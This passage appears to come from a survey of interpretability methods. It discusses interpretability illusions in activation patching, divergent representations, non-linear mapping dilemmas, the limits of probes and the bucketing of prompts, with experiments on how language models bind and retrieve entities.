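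They illustrate the problem with a network that takes in a number $x$, stores it as $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero, so the signal passes through $h_3$. Now take the run on 1 and patch in the run on 5, but only along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (1, 0, 1) + \big[(5, 0, 5)\cdot v - (1, 0, 1)\cdot v\big]\, v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

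The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the stored input, but $h_3$ is still 1. The patch reads the difference between the two runs from $h_1$, which the network ignores, and writes it into $h_2$, which the network does not otherwise use.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. They trained two directions at the last token to carry the order of the two names, one in a feed-forward block and one in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that later computation does not use. For the residual stream, this was the part that the three main heads fetching the name do not read.

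| What they patched | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 47% | 4% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 14% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 128% | 63% |

A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model, on average, scored the wrong name above the correct one. Most of the effect of the direction in the feed-forward block comes from the part that should not matter, and swapping the block's whole activation did not weaken the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem because every update at a token goes through it, while information can bypass a feed-forward block.

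*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the check also rejects good directions. In the toy network, patching $h_3$ alone gives the output 5, but removing the ignored part of its direction reduces this to 1.8. The output falls only because the remaining direction is left at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the output to 5, but the rescaled remainder of the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, so neither version of the check singles out the bad direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between the two directions is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer makes them swap roles.

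The deeper disagreement is about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues argue that inputs naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that carries a variable will usually include some of this variation. They also regard switching 4 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, given that the model does the task correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had defended the weaker measure because several components can share one signal, so three components with this much effect would together change the answer. A second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is easier to criticise because it used a separately trained direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say each direction would probably not work for any other pair.

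The two groups disagree less about GPT-2. In their search, Wu and colleagues switched 70 per cent of answers by intervening on the residual stream and 4 per cent by intervening on the feed-forward block, so both groups found the usable signal in the residual stream.

### States the model never reaches by itself

A patch that involves no training can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods produce vectors unlike those in ordinary runs. These methods include adding an average difference, as Feng and Steinhardt did to exchange binding tags.

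In their worked example, one unit of a small network computes $\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is zero for every natural input. To turn an input of class B into class A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes:

$$(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5).$$

The unit's value rises to 0.5, which alone switches the decision to A. The patch has the predicted effect, but it works through a unit that plays no part in recognising real members of class A.

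Grant and colleagues stress that leaving the natural range does not by itself invalidate a result, since the difference may lie in directions that later layers ignore. For the binding tags, the recovery after both exchanges is reassuring, because a stray pathway that switched the answer after each single exchange would also need its effects to cancel almost perfectly after both. Swapping a whole vector avoids part of the problem, because the model produced that vector itself, though never alongside the other tokens in the new prompt.

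### When the mapping does the work

Some researchers suspect that networks store certain variables in ways that no fixed set of directions can capture. Finding such variables would require a more flexible mapping between the vector and the variables of the causal model. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on the mapping, any network matches any algorithm for the task it solves. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states and that every answer is reachable from every layer.

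This is because each state then identifies its entire input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can work out both inputs, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose a state that makes the network give that answer. Because the mapping itself computes the algorithm's answer, the match is not evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

In practice, too, flexible mappings reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on the task about John and Mary in untrained Pythia models. Linear mappings came close to this only once the model was fully trained. The flexible mapping failed when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest giving a lot of weight to transfer to new inputs when judging such results.

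Philosophers have raised a similar problem, arguing that under a loose enough definition of implementation, even a rock implements every computer program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the new result, but only if the mapping is completely unconstrained. The question is then which constraints are reasonable. The usual answer is to allow only linear mappings, which assumes that networks store variables linearly.

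Even that restriction is not always enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B, when adding two-digit numbers, stores whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the stored value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. A search over rotations found no such variable, but a search over rotations followed by a linear map in just two dimensions did.

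Two further results suggest that the model does not use the dimensions identified with this map. First, removing both dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is not conclusive by itself, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Second, the same kind of map could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense as addition. The map had apparently combined one direction that differs between the two kinds of sum with another that shifts the answer.

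Neither of these problems affects the main experiments on the three retrieval mechanisms, which swapped whole vectors and fitted no mapping. Prakash and colleagues trained a mask to find the pointer's subspace, but it could only keep or drop directions along which the vectors already varied, and swapping whole vectors at the same place had already worked. An artificial effect is therefore much less likely than with a freely trained linear map.

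### What it means when a probe finds nothing

In "Alice lives in the capital city of France", no probe can read the country from the vector at "Alice", because that vector can't depend on later tokens. This is not evidence that "Alice" plays no part in retrieving the country, since, as Ravulapalli and Chadha point out, an entity's vector can still hold an address that a later token associates with the value.

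Feng and Steinhardt switched almost every answer by swapping only the names' tags. A researcher who had only probed the names for countries would have dismissed the name tokens.

A fairer probe for the value would examine a later token. Ravulapalli and Chadha also suggest changing the value stored there for one entity and checking that the answer about that entity changes while answers about the other entities do not. Even at the right token, a failed linear probe only shows that a weighted sum fitted to the available examples could not recover the information. The model may store it in another form or spread it over several tokens.

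A patch that changes nothing is similarly ambiguous. Other parts of the network may hold the same information, and some components become active only when another stops working normally.

### Sorting prompts by whether the explanation works

Interchange intervention accuracy is an average, so very different situations can produce the same value. Suppose researchers test swaps between all 4,950 pairs of 100 prompts, and 16 per cent of the pairs behave as predicted. The explanation might be completely right for 40 prompts and useless for the other 60, since 40 prompts form 780 pairs, about 16 per cent of the total. Or the successes might be scattered at random, in which case researchers would very rarely find more than five prompts that all work with one another.

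Li and colleagues developed a method for telling such cases apart:

1. Keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Choose a place to patch and a causal model to test.
3. Connect two prompts if swaps between them give the predicted answer in both directions, then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new prompt belongs to.

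One patching experiment tested retrieval by order of mention in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt had ten groups, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and a question about who had filled one of the containers. Swapping the last token's vector after layer 15 between two prompts gave the result the causal model predicted for only 24 per cent of the pairs. Most of the questions that the causal model explained were about the first three groups or the last one, while most of the rest were about the six groups in between.

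Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found this same U-shape by sorting their results by position. The new method found it without using the positions, which is useful when nobody knows what separates the successes from the failures.

A bucket's high score is partly due to selection, so performance on new prompts is the more important test. When a classifier selected new prompts using only the queried group's place in the list, 90 per cent of swaps succeeded. When a classifier used features of the model's internal state, 98 per cent succeeded. Place in the list therefore accounts for most of the boundary, but apparently not all of it.

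In the logic task, the failures also helped improve the explanation. Li and colleagues began with a causal model whose only variable was the final answer, and found an early state that matched it in about 78 per cent of swaps. Among the inputs where it worked, "A and B" was almost always false, so the answer depended only on C. This suggested that the state held C and the causal model needed a separate variable for "A and B".

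For binding, the method shows where retrieval by order fails but not what the model does instead. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they mostly tested explanations with a single variable, and that large buckets may be harder to find when several variables interact.

### What the usual prompts leave out

The prompts in the Gemma test came from one sentence pattern and lists of 20 people, 20 containers and 20 liquids. Templates like this let researchers change one fact while every other token stays the same, which makes patching much easier to interpret. Ordinary text refers to people by pronouns, spreads facts over several sentences and mentions the same entity many times. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the wording and added filler, but this tests only a small part of that variation. The pointer's subspace also differed between the two sets of stories that Prakash and colleagues used,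 so details found with one template may not carry over to another.

Many studies use entities that are single tokens. A name like "Pietro Mennea" takes four tokens, and the model might not identify the person until the last one. A pointer to that last token would not be enough to produce the name, because the model has to start with the first token and then continue correctly. This might require further lookups, which experiments with single-token answers cannot detect.

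Researchers filter for correct answers because a failed swap is weak evidence against an explanation if the model cannot do the task. But the mechanism they find then describes only the model's successes. This hardly matters when accuracy is 98 per cent, as in the longer lists of bound entities. In harder tasks, the filter may discard most of the prompts, and the model might handle those differently. Studies that examine errors directly, such as Biran and colleagues' work on two-step questions, are a useful complement.

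Finally, patching requires access to every internal state, which outside researchers have only for models with public weights. Llama-3.1-405B is the largest model in which they have tested lookbacks. For closed commercial models they can measure only answers, and the work on binding capacity showed that answers alone are not enough to tell whether a model has lost a fact or failed to find it. The developers of those models could run the same experiments.

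| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that succeeds | The vector contains the information in a simple form | Whether the model uses it |
| Linear probe that fails | A weighted sum could not recover the information at that token | Whether it exists in another form or place, and whether the token serves as an address |
| Swap of a whole vector | Something in the vector influences the answer; rivals that predict a different answer are wrong for these prompts | Which part of the vector matters, and whether an untested rival predicts the same answer |
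| Swap of a trained subspace | Changing these directions is enough to change the answer as predicted | Whether the model relies on them in ordinary runs |
| Removal of a subspace or component | A large drop in accuracy means that the model needs it | Whether a small drop means that it is unused or that other parts compensate |
| Attention knockout | A large drop means that important information takes this route | What the information is, and whether it can also take other routes |
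| Path patching | Which components influence one another | What each component computes |
| Bucketing | Which prompts a causal model explains | What the network does on the others |
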